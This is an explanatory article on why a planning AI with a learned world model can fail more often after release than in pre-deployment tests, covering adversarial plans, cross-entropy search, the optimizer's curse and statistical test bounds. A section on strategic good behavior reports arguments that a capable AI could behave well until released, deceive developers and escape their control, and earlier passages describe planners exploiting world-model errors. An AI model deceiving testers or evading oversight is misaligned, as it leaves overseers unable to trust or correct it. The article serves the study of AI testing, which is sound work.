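# Why a planning system can search further after release than in its own pre-deployment test

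## What is a planner, and why test its world model by running the planner itself?

A planning system is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Its two main parts are a world model, which predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and a planner, the search procedure that proposes action sequences, scores them with the world model and picks one. Engineers can write a world model by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, or train one on data. Researchers use planning systems to steer robot arms and simulated vehicles, and large language models can now write the rules of a game as program code that a planner can use in its search.

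World models of anything complicated contain errors. Because the planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, it can pick one whose predicted outcome is good only because the world model is wrong. Developers want to find such sequences before they release a system, and one way is to run the planner and execute what it picks.

### A robot, a wall and two costs

In the Wall task, a simulated robot, little more than a dot, stands in one of two rooms separated by a wall with a single door. The robot gets a picture of the place it should reach, such as a spot in the other room. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used this task as one of several to study how planning goes wrong in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. Their world model for the task, DINO-WM, predicts the result of five small moves at a time, and a plan consists of five such blocks, or 25 moves.

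DINO-WM predicts lists of numbers rather than pictures. A neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into one such list, the latent state. A second network, the predictor, takes the latent state and the next block of moves and outputs the latent state that should follow. The predictor then takes its own output and the next block of moves as input, so five rounds give a predicted end state for the whole plan. Here, ẑ denotes that predicted end state and g denotes the encoded goal picture.

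The predicted cost of a plan is how far from the goal the world model predicts the plan will end. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small world model of the same type, uses the squared distance ‖ẑ − g‖², where ẑ is the predicted encoding of the final camera image and g is the encoding of the goal. The true cost is how far from the goal the plan ends when the robot executes it. To measure it, a tester runs the plan, encodes the final camera image as z and computes ‖z − g‖².

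A plan is adversarial if the world model predicts that it will succeed but it fails when executed. The term comes from image classifiers, where a picture optimized to be classified as a cat may not look like anything to a person. In one of Tian and colleagues' Wall examples, the world model predicted that the robot would reach the goal, but in the simulator the robot ended up on the wrong side of the wall. They traced the problem on this task to the training data, where the robot moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned to underestimate by half how far an action shifts the position, though its error on held-out data looked normal.

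### The cross-entropy method

The moves are continuous, so no planner can try every plan. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans, keeps the best-scored ones and samples again near them. With the setting that Tian and colleagues took over from the released software, it goes like this:

1. Sample. The planner draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution. In the first round the draws are close to aimless wandering.
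2. Score. The world model predicts where each sequence ends, which gives 300 predicted costs.
3. Keep the best. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and drops the other 270.
4. Resample. It computes the mean and the spread of those 30, uses them as the new Gaussian, and returns to the first step.

After 30 rounds, the planner outputs the mean of the last distribution as its plan. One plan takes 300 × 30 = 9,000 evaluations and, at five predictions each, 45,000 calls to the predictor. On the Wall task, a few of the first 300 sequences might lead toward the door by chance. The planner samples the next 300 around those, and after some rounds most samples follow roughly the same route.

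No step in this loop checks the predictions against the real room. As Tian and colleagues point out, a candidate can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model underestimates its cost, and CEM keeps both kinds. The final mean is also an average of sequences with low predicted costs, so it may not be one of the 9,000 sequences the planner scored.

The figure of 9,000 is one choice of search budget, which is the compute allowed for one decision or task. Budgets can be counted in candidates, iterations or tokens, and published ones vary considerably. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 300 samples and 15 iterations for one kind of robot task, and 120 samples in a single iteration for another. A second setting is the planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead the planner predicts before it acts. A longer horizon lets the robot find a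 roundabout way through the door, but Maes and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate along the way. They address this by replanning, in which the robot executes only the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the robot replans at every control step, with only three CEM iterations each time.

### What a proof about a world model proves

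One family of safety proposals is built around a world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may fail to find the serious failures. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

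For the robot, the specification could be "never touch the wall", and the verifier could prove that a given plan satisfies it. But if the world model halves the length of every move, as DINO-WM did with positions, the robot may still drive into the wall despite a flawless proof, because the verifier has only proved what happens in the model.

This has happened with machine-checked proofs. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI system learn the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game by playing it, write those rules in the proof language Lean, and prove the minimum budget needed to win. On two levels, the researchers set the budget one unit below the true minimum. In all six runs, Lean accepted the system's proof that no sequence of moves could win within the budget. But in two runs the proven minimum was too high: 20 instead of 19, and 47 instead of 36. Although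 the deductions were valid, the learned rules left out moves that the game allows, such as collecting fuel by growing the player's block onto it. When told only that a win was possible with a smaller budget than it had proved necessary, the system went back to the game, corrected its rules and proved the right minimums.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model, and they suggest two ways to deal with this limitation. One is to make the model cautious, so that it allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, a model might allow each move to carry the robot anywhere from zero to three units. This is vague, but a proof that holds for all those distances also holds for the real one. The other way is to bound the probability of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably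 safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 percent, this lower bound is 78 percent for 25 steps and 37 percent for 100.

The error rate ε is hard to measure because the bound needs its value for the steps the system will actually take. Measuring how often a world model errs on recorded trajectories is easy, but a planner that chooses among thousands of plans by predicted cost does not take typical steps, and it may take unusually many of the ones the model gets wrong.

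### An early example from Doom

In the best-known demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained a world model on the recordings, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

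In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all during some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move so that it went out. No such trick exists in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber made it harder to find by raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the world model's predictions, and they compared scores in the learned simulator with scores in the game:

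| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the actual game, so the two controllers that did almost perfectly in the learned simulator were no better than chance outside it. The top row is a weak example of exploitation because, at a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so any policy would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are a better example, since the optimization had to find a particular way of moving.

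Ha and Schmidhuber's controller finished learning before it played the real game. But a CEM planner starts a new search for every decision, so for as long as it is in use, it keeps generating candidates that could hit an error.

### Why use the deployed planner as the tester

The usual way to check a world model is to hold back some recorded data and measure how well the model predicts it. This is easy and worth doing, but it is a surprisingly poor guide to how well the model will work for planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a two-room task much like Wall. Their one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. On short trips, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. On long trips, that ordering no longer held, and the two most accurate versions finished farther from the goal than a robot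 making random moves. Each version came from a single training run, on one task, so the size of the effect may not carry over. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) similarly concludes that one cannot infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone.

Running the planner tests the world model on the kinds of plans that the search will consider after release. Recorded trajectories cover only what the robot did during data collection. CEM concentrates its 9,000 evaluations on plans with low predicted cost, and on the Wall task this led it toward moves larger than any in the recordings. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) makes the same argument for world models written as code, which developers typically accept once they predict sampled game moves accurately. In its starkest example, a small game built for the purpose, a faulty routine for inferring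 the game's state passed 8,156 checks without a mismatch, but the player that relied on it lost every game. This constructed example shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is. Still, the paper's proposal to test the model on situations that the search visits, or by playing, seems right.

Running the planner also spares the tester from guessing which of the world model's errors matter, because an error shows up in the results if it changes what the robot ends up doing. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to guess. The study took 300 candidate plans from the same starting point and split the model's error into two parts. One part is common to all the candidates, as if the model placed every endpoint a little too far to the left. The other is the error in how the endpoints differ from one another, which is what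 the planner needs in order to choose. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences ranked the plans better than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with another model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. A tester who corrects the largest error may therefore be correcting the wrong one, and which error matters more depends on the setting.

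The third advantage is that the planner already exists. Tian and colleagues ran their test without training anything new or changing the planner, and they suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first look. Developers can also use the failures to improve the world model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a loop in which developers run the planner in the real environment, add its failed attempts to the training data, retrain the world model on the combined data and repeat.

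Running the planner mainly reveals plans that the world model rates too highly, because the planner picks those plans. If the model wrongly predicts that the door is shut, the planner discards every route through it and the test doesn't reveal the mistake. The missing moves in Pan and colleagues' puzzle game were errors of this second kind. Overly optimistic predictions are usually the more urgent problem for a robot that might do damage, but a test that finds none is little evidence that the model has no overly pessimistic ones. A run also puts no bound on the errors it has missed. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where automated tools that search for failing inputs from the outside are at level 4 and strong guarantees begin at level 8. Testers that search differently from the planner might find more errors.

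### How to score a run

In a pre-deployment run, testers run the system before its release to find errors in its world model. They give the planner a set of problems and its usual search budget, execute the plan it picks for each one, in reality or in a trusted simulator, and compare the plan's predicted cost with its true cost. A plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost is adversarial. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every CEM iteration, each time from the original starting position. This reveals problems that the planner had solved after ten iterations, say, but lost by the thirtieth. The share of solved problems lost this way ranged from 0 to 68 percent across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tried.

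Finding out whether a plan works requires executing it. On the Wall problems that CEM had solved at some point, the predicted cost distinguished later failures from successes about as well as chance.

Testers need to choose carefully what to execute and how to judge it. Because replanning lets the robot recover from a bad plan, a high success rate over whole episodes can hide how often a single search goes wrong. The true cost, as defined above, also relies on the system's own encoder. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Min and colleagues found that this distance was nearly useless for ranking plans even when computed from the actual outcomes, so a tester should also measure where the cube physically ended up. The simulator must not share the world model's mistakes. One built from the same mislabeled positions as DINO-WM would have passed the same bad plans. The choice of problems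 can also outweigh every other factor. When Singh changed only how the goal was constructed, keeping the same weights, planner and 50 episodes, success fell from 84 percent to 8 percent.

### Search reach

A planner's search reach is all the situations and plans it evaluates across everything it is asked to do. A run covers only the part evaluated during it. Tian and colleagues' Wall test had 148 problems with 9,000 evaluations each, so it covered about 1.3 million candidate plans, all 25 moves long and set in the same two rooms.

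Five things can widen the search reach after release:

- The operator can raise the search budget, so that the planner evaluates more candidates for each decision.
- The planning horizon can grow, which brings in longer plans that the run never contained.
- The system can change through online adaptation, meaning any change after release to its weights, world model, memory or tools.
- New tasks and new users can start the search from other situations and point it at other goals.
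- The operator can run many instances, or copies of the system, each of which searches on its own problems.

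## Why can the same system find more errors after release than before?

These changes can let the planner make many more decisions of the kind the test contained, which gives a rare failure more chances to occur. They can also lead to decisions of a kind the test did not contain, and a test without failures gives no statistical guarantee about those.

### More draws from the same distribution

Suppose a planner with fixed settings receives problems at random from a fixed collection, and each plan it picks fails with probability p when executed, independently of the others. The chance that N plans all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. However small p is, this approaches 1 as N grows. Here are the figures for a test of 100,000 plans and a deployment of 100 million:

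| Failure rate p | Chance of a failure in the test | Chance of a failure after release | Expected failures after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |

At a failure rate of one in a million, nine out of ten such tests would find no failures, and the same planner, unchanged, would then fail about 100 times in use.

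Testers do not know the failure rate p, but they can calculate an upper bound on it from a test of n plans with no failures. The largest p that would still produce n successes in a row 5 percent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence bound the rule of three. After 100,000 clean test plans, p could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, so 100 million deployed plans could contain about 3,000 failures.

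That is an upper limit. For a best guess, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, describes Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1/(n + 2). This would mean about 1,000 failures in the same deployment. The rule treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, which is probably too pessimistic for a system that engineers built to work.

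By the rule of three, testers need about 3N test plans without a failure to be 95 percent confident that N deployed plans will contain fewer than one failure on average. Here that means 300 million test plans. A physical robot that executes one plan a minute gets through 100,000 in 69 days, but it would need about 570 years for 300 million. Software can be tested much faster. Böhme recalls that Hamlet and Voas once expected anything beyond 100 million failure-free runs to remain "forever untestable", and that some 25 years later Google's testing service was running 10 trillion inputs a day. A fast and trustworthy simulator might speed up the testing of a planner in a similar way, though by less.

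Only executed plans count toward n, not candidates that the planner only scored. Even if the planner had solved all 148 problems in Tian and colleagues' Wall test, the rule of three would still have allowed a failure rate of up to about 2 percent. Executing the plan after each of the 30 CEM iterations yields more data, but these are not independent trials because plans for the same problem resemble one another. The problems also have to be new. If developers find a failure, fix the world model and rerun the old problems, a clean result may only mean that the fix worked on those problems.

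### The optimizer's curse

So far p has been fixed, but it depends on how many candidates the planner compares before it picks one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why in the setting of business decisions. The option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates have no bias, because choosing by estimated value favors options that happen to be overestimated. Among three options of equal value, each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

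For a planner, the relevant error is a candidate's true cost minus its predicted cost. Suppose the N candidates are about equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s. The true cost of the candidate the planner picks will then exceed its predicted cost by about s√(2 ln N). This gap is 4.3s for ten thousand candidates, roughly the number CEM evaluates for one decision on the Wall task, and 6.1s for a hundred million.

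The formula comes from a short argument. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t, exp(tM) is at most the sum of the N terms exp(t · error), and each of those terms averages exp(t²s²/2). The average of M is therefore at most (ln N)/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N). Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the bound does not require the errors to be independent. This is useful because CEM samples its candidates close together, and similar plans tend to have similar errors. With independent errors, the actual averages are a little below the bound, at about 3.9s and 5.7s according to an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

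Whether the candidates are nearly equal matters. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, reran simulations after finding a programming error, and the average disappointment shrank as the true values of the options moved further apart. If one route to the door is far better than all the others, small errors seldom change the choice. An overrated plan also doesn't necessarily fail, because it can end somewhat farther from the goal than predicted and still be good enough.

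With Gaussian errors, this would be a fairly mild problem. Going from ten thousand candidates to a hundred million would raise the overrating by a factor of only about 1.4. The overrating grows much more if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a Gaussian. If the chance of an error larger than x falls off as x^(−α), the largest of N errors grows roughly as N^(1/α). The same increase in candidates then makes the largest error about ten times larger for α = 4 and a hundred times larger for α = 2.

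Learned world models may well be closer to the heavy-tailed case, since a neural network can be accurate near its training data and badly wrong elsewhere. A predicted squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the planner cannot overrate a plan by more than its true squared distance, but a single bad prediction can still make it choose the wrong plan. Suppose the world model is right about almost everything, but wrongly predicts that one candidate in a million will pass through the wall and land exactly on the goal. A planner that draws 9,000 candidates at random will find such a plan in about 0.9 percent of its decisions. With a million candidates, it will find one in 63 percent, and each time the false plan will have the best score. The next section covers experiments on how real planners behave as their search grows.

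### What software testers do about unseen behavior

The rule of three uses only the number of trials and the fact that none failed. Böhme proposes using more of the test results in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and records any crashes. Böhme compares this to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest, where each input is an insect and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. Ecologists use the number of species they caught exactly once to estimate how much they have missed.

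The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If f₁ is the number of species that turned up exactly once among n inputs, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is about f₁/n, which is called the Good-Turing discovery probability. If we set aside each input in turn, exactly f₁ of the n inputs belong to a species that doesn't appear among the others, so a share f₁/n of them would have been discoveries. Since an input that causes a new type of crash also belongs to a new species, the probability of discovering a new species is an upper bound on the probability of discovering a new type of crash.

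In Böhme's example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image library without causing a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, which gives a Good-Turing discovery probability of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the probability had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The rule of three would give a bound on crashes about 30 times lower at 24 hours, because it ignores new paths that do no harm. The Good-Turing figure is the looser bound here, but it measures how often the test still produces behavior that nobody has examined, which a count of failures leaves out.

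A tester could do the same with a planner by sorting its executed plans into kinds, for example by route or by which objects the robot touches. If 20 kinds had appeared exactly once in 1,000 plans, about 2 percent of further plans would be of a new kind, even if every plan so far had succeeded. This estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the kinds, and robot plans have no natural unit comparable to a path through code.

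According to Böhme, such estimates hold only within the fuzzer's search space. A fuzzer that generates only short inputs provides no estimate for a flaw that only a long input triggers, just as a test with 25-move plans provides none for plans of 100 moves. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), a companion paper, also limits the estimate to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. For a planner, this corresponds to a deployed search no larger than the tested one.

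The other condition is that the chance of hitting each species stays the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers are designed to violate it. A greybox fuzzer saves every input that reaches new code and modifies the saved inputs to make more, so each discovery makes neighboring discoveries more likely. In the image library, the number of known paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours. It then rose sharply, reaching 5,392 by the end of the week. An estimate made just before the rise would have greatly understated how much was left to find.

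*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fixed sampling systematically underestimate the risk of such adaptive searches. An engineer who relies on them to decide when to stop might need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposed new estimators, but the problem is still not solved. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested two of them on eight programs. The Reset estimator put the discovery probability too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, an error that can lead to the release of an unsafe program. The Mean Local estimator, which makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, was typically about 70 times too high, which wastes testing time. The paper's own improved version of Mean Local was still about 30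 times too high.

CEM is adaptive too, but it starts over for every problem, whereas a greybox fuzzer builds on its discoveries for the whole campaign. Planner testers can therefore count one executed plan per problem as one trial, which keeps the adaptation inside the trial. The rule of three then remains valid as long as the problems are independent and the settings stay the same. It stops being valid if testers count candidates as trials, or if the system carries what it learned on one problem over to the next.

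### Draws from a different distribution

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher formulated the safety test objection on behalf of skeptics of catastrophic AI risk: if developers test a system rigorously in a constrained environment before they release it, the test should show whether it is safe. Makers of self-driving cars test this way, and at first it seems that the same approach should work for AI systems in general.

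One reply, the context disaster argument, compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. If someone draws many balls at random from barrel A and all are white, barrel A probably contains few black balls. The draws alone don't support the same conclusion about barrel B. They may still be informative if the two barrels are similar, but the conclusion then depends on the reasons for thinking so rather than on the number of draws.

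Anyone can claim that the future will differ from the past, even that electrons will have a new mass next year, so the argument needs a specific reason to expect a difference that matters. For a system that searches, that reason is called "more options, more problems". Let A be the set of plans that the planner can find in the test, and let B be a larger set, containing all of A, that it can find after release. In each set, the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Since every plan in A is also in B, the predicted cost of the new choice is at most that of the old one, but its true cost could be anything. The planner picks a plan outside A only when that plan has a lower predicted cost than every plan in A.

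Suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts a gap at the far end of the wall, too far away to reach in 25 moves. In a test with 25-move plans, the planner sends the robot through the door every time, and every run succeeds. If the operator then allows 50 moves, the planner can find plans that use the false gap. For some goals, the model will predict that the gap gets the robot closer than the door does, so the planner will choose the gap. Adding more problems to the test would not have revealed this error, because the plans would still have been limited to 25 moves.

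The argument was originally about faulty goals. In the usual example, developers tell an AI system to produce smiles. While its abilities are limited, the best way to do this is to make people happy. Once it can build things at the scale of molecules, it can produce far more smiles by manufacturing tiny smiling faces. This system predicts the results of its actions correctly but pursues the wrong goal. A wider set of options can also expose errors in a planner's world model, even when its goal is correct. Correcting the errors found in the smaller set of options does not rule this out, because those corrections concern plans that the planner could already reach.

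How much the test still guarantees after release depends on how the plans differ from those in the test. If no plan is more than k times as likely after release as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most k times the test's rate, and the rule of three becomes 3k/n. With k = 10, the 100,000 clean plans still limit the failure rate to 3 in 10,000. But if the planner now picks some plans that it could never have picked in the test, no finite k exists, and the test can't rule out that all of those plans fail. If they make up 1 percent of the deployment, that would be a million failures in 100 million plans, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three allows when the distribution doesn't change. This is the worst case, and most new plans may work. Still, it suggests that a tester who has already run 100,000 clean plans will often gain more by looking for kinds of plans that are missing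 than by running another 100,000 of the same kind.

### How the five changes divide

| Change after release | More draws of the tested kind | Draws of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Larger search budget | Yes, more candidates per decision | Yes, if the search is adaptive |
| Longer planning horizon | No | Yes, longer plans |
| Online adaptation | No | Yes, because the system itself has changed |
| New tasks and users | Only where the tasks resemble those in the test | Yes, other starting situations and goals |
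| More instances | Yes, more decisions in total | Only if the copies get new tasks or affect one another |

The search budget belongs in both columns because of how CEM works. Even if a planner drew all its candidates from one fixed distribution, the failure rate from the test would not carry over exactly to a larger budget, because the best of a million candidates is a different sort of plan from the best of a thousand. CEM also changes the distribution from round to round. If the test stopped after 30 rounds and the deployed planner runs 100, the last 70 rounds sample from distributions that never arose in the test. Drawing more samples per round has a similar effect, since it changes which plans are among the best and so shifts the search from the second round on.

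Adding more instances is the easiest change to reason about. If a thousand copies work on the same mix of problems with the same settings, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ still applies with a larger N, although copies that share a world model also share its errors. A longer planning horizon is the hardest change to reason about, because its effect depends on plans that the test did not include and so cannot be calculated from the test.

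### Strategic good behavior is a separate problem

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* prompted Danaher's discussion, answered the safety test objection differently. He argued that a sufficiently capable system with bad goals could work out that its developers will release it only if it behaves well, and so behave well until then. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that agents far better than people at long-term planning have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this once the agents are capable enough. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

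The search gap can arise without deception. The planner on the Wall task cannot detect whether it is in a test. Given the same picture, goal and random numbers, it outputs the same plan before and after release. It can still fail more often in use, because it makes more decisions or faces different ones. The two problems also need different remedies. Hiding the test from a system might help against deception, but it would not fix rare errors in a world model. Running more plans over a wider range of problems helps with those errors, but a deceptive system could pass the larger test as well.

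Danaher objected that Bostrom's reply seems to imply that no amount of test evidence could ever rule out a hidden danger. He compared this to the position of sceptical theists, who hold that any apparent evil might serve some divine purpose that people cannot see. The search gap does not make tests uninformative in this way. If a safe system and a perfectly deceptive one would both pass a test, passing it is no evidence either way. But a planner that fails on average once in every 1,000 plans has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 independent plans without a failure. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate that high, as long as the planner keeps the tested settings and faces the same mix of problems.

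## What happens when a planner searches harder in the same world model?

An operator can raise a planner's search budget with one setting and leave the world model unchanged. In some experiments, a larger budget made the plans far better, but in others the plans got worse while their predicted scores kept improving. Most of the difference seems to depend on which errors the world model makes and whether the search encounters them.

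### An observation from 2019

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack by an agent on its own model. They expected a more efficient optimizer to be more likely to exploit the model's errors. In one example, the task was to raise production in a simulated chemical reactor with three valves from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. They trained a model on recordings of a conventional controller and then optimized the valve settings against it. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they executed it, the reactor's behavior differed greatly from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

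They also ran two optimizers on the same learned models. On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, predicted and true rewards stayed close with both optimizers. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with many more ways to move, the predicted rewards exceeded the true ones. The gap was noticeable with CEM and much larger with Adam, which uses the model's gradients to improve a plan directly. CEM's gap was smaller because it was the weaker optimizer here.

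Boney and colleagues also noticed that replanning in effect added iterations to one long search, because their planner started each new search from the previous solution.

### The Wall task at 11, 30 and 60 iterations

Tian and colleagues found that the CEM planner's success rate on 148 Wall problems peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. Across Wall and two other tasks, the predicted cost kept falling during the search, by a factor of 30 to 200, while the true cost stopped falling early or began to rise.

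Suppose developers run their pre-deployment test with 11 iterations, and an operator with faster hardware then allows 60. The test would record 65 failures, so the planner would already look unreliable. But success would be highest in the last iteration tested and the predicted cost would still be falling, which both suggest that a longer search would do better. After release, the planner would instead fail about 107 of the same problems, including at least 42 that it had solved in the test with the same weights, rooms and goals.

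To see why the search goes wrong late, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration at a time and compared their predicted and true costs. When the model predicted that one candidate would have a lower cost than another, the true difference was on average 85 percent of the predicted difference at iteration 10, but only 44 percent at iteration 20. This is probably because late candidates resemble one another, so the model's errors account for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost. On this task, the errors favor moves that are too large, because DINO-WM underestimates how far an action shifts the robot.

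Long searches are not harmful in themselves. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on corrected positions, the planner solved 82 percent of the problems with the same 30 iterations. Fine-tuning on the original, faulty positions barely helped. On a smaller set of 50 problems, the planner solved 42 percent with that model and 84 percent with the corrected one.

A planner can also search harder in more than one way, by trying more candidates per iteration or by running more iterations. Tripling the candidates from 300 to 900 raised success on Wall from 39 to 45 percent, while doubling the iterations instead lowered it to 28 percent. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, tripling the candidates lowered success from 64 to 59 percent and doubling the iterations left it unchanged. None of these larger budgets brought a statistically significant gain. A tester who records only the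 total number of evaluations would miss that the two kinds of increase can have different effects.

### How often planners lose problems they had solved

A planner's adversarial rate is how often its final plan fails on problems that it solved at some iteration. Some of the 13 combinations that Tian and colleagues tested use JEPA-WM, another world model that predicts latent states. Some use MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a planner that averages all its sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs.

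| Task | World model | Planner | Solved problems lost by the end | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
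| PushT | LeWorldModel | CEM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Reacher is a jointed arm, PushT has a robot push a T-shaped block into position, TwoRoom resembles Wall, and PointMaze steers a ball through a maze. Seven combinations lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. The seven include both planners and all three world models, so the effect is not specific to one piece of software. The division between the two groups is not sharp, though. Losing 15 of 104 problems is not very different from losing 15 of 178, and a planner that lost none of 50 could still have a true loss rate of several percent.

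The adversarial rate is also larger than the drop in success. A problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans works, so a planner whose plans land near the edge of the goal region will lose some problems by chance. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point but only about 83 at its best single iteration. Chance can't fully explain the losses, however. Tian and colleagues could compare a successful plan with the later failing one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost.

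### Why the predictions give no warning

The scores that Tian and colleagues tested would give an operator who raises the budget little help in catching bad plans before executing them. On problems that CEM had already solved, they measured how well each score separates later plans that fail from those that still succeed. They report the chance that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost was about as good as chance on Wall and reached only 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example, a common way to detect unfamiliar inputs, did no better than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

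CEM adjusts the actions until the predicted end state looks like the goal, whether or not those actions would really lead there. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real camera frames are. If a check examines only the predicted future, these plans will therefore look normal, with the robot at its goal.

The planned actions reveal slightly more. On Wall, the share of moves larger than any in the training data reached 0.63. But limiting every move to the recorded range only lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent, and the rate stayed at 16 percent on Cube, where most adversarial plans combine ordinary moves into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Tian and colleagues had more success with a repair, covered in a later section, that compares the planned actions with the predicted movement.

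### Search failures and scoring failures

A plan can fail because the planner searched too little or because it relied on a wrong prediction, and the failure alone doesn't show which. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by using tasks with a known solution, such as the actions from the demonstration that produced the goal picture. It compares the predicted cost of this solution with the lowest predicted cost among the candidates that CEM tried. If the known solution has the lower cost, CEM never sampled it, and the paper calls this a search failure. Otherwise, some candidate has a predicted cost at least as low as that of a plan that works, and the paper calls this a scoring failure.

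On PushT, most failures were search failures. On tasks from Metaworld, a collection of jobs for a simulated robot arm, every one was a scoring failure. Jia and colleagues predicted that a larger search would lower the true cost much more consistently on PushT, and they wrote this down before measuring any true costs. They then gave CEM four times as many candidates per iteration:

| Task | World model | Search failures among all failures | Correlation between changes in predicted and true cost | Successes before and after |
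|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 29 of 34 | 0.51 | 62 → 70 of 96 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 23 of 28 | 0.24 | 68 → 70 of 96 |
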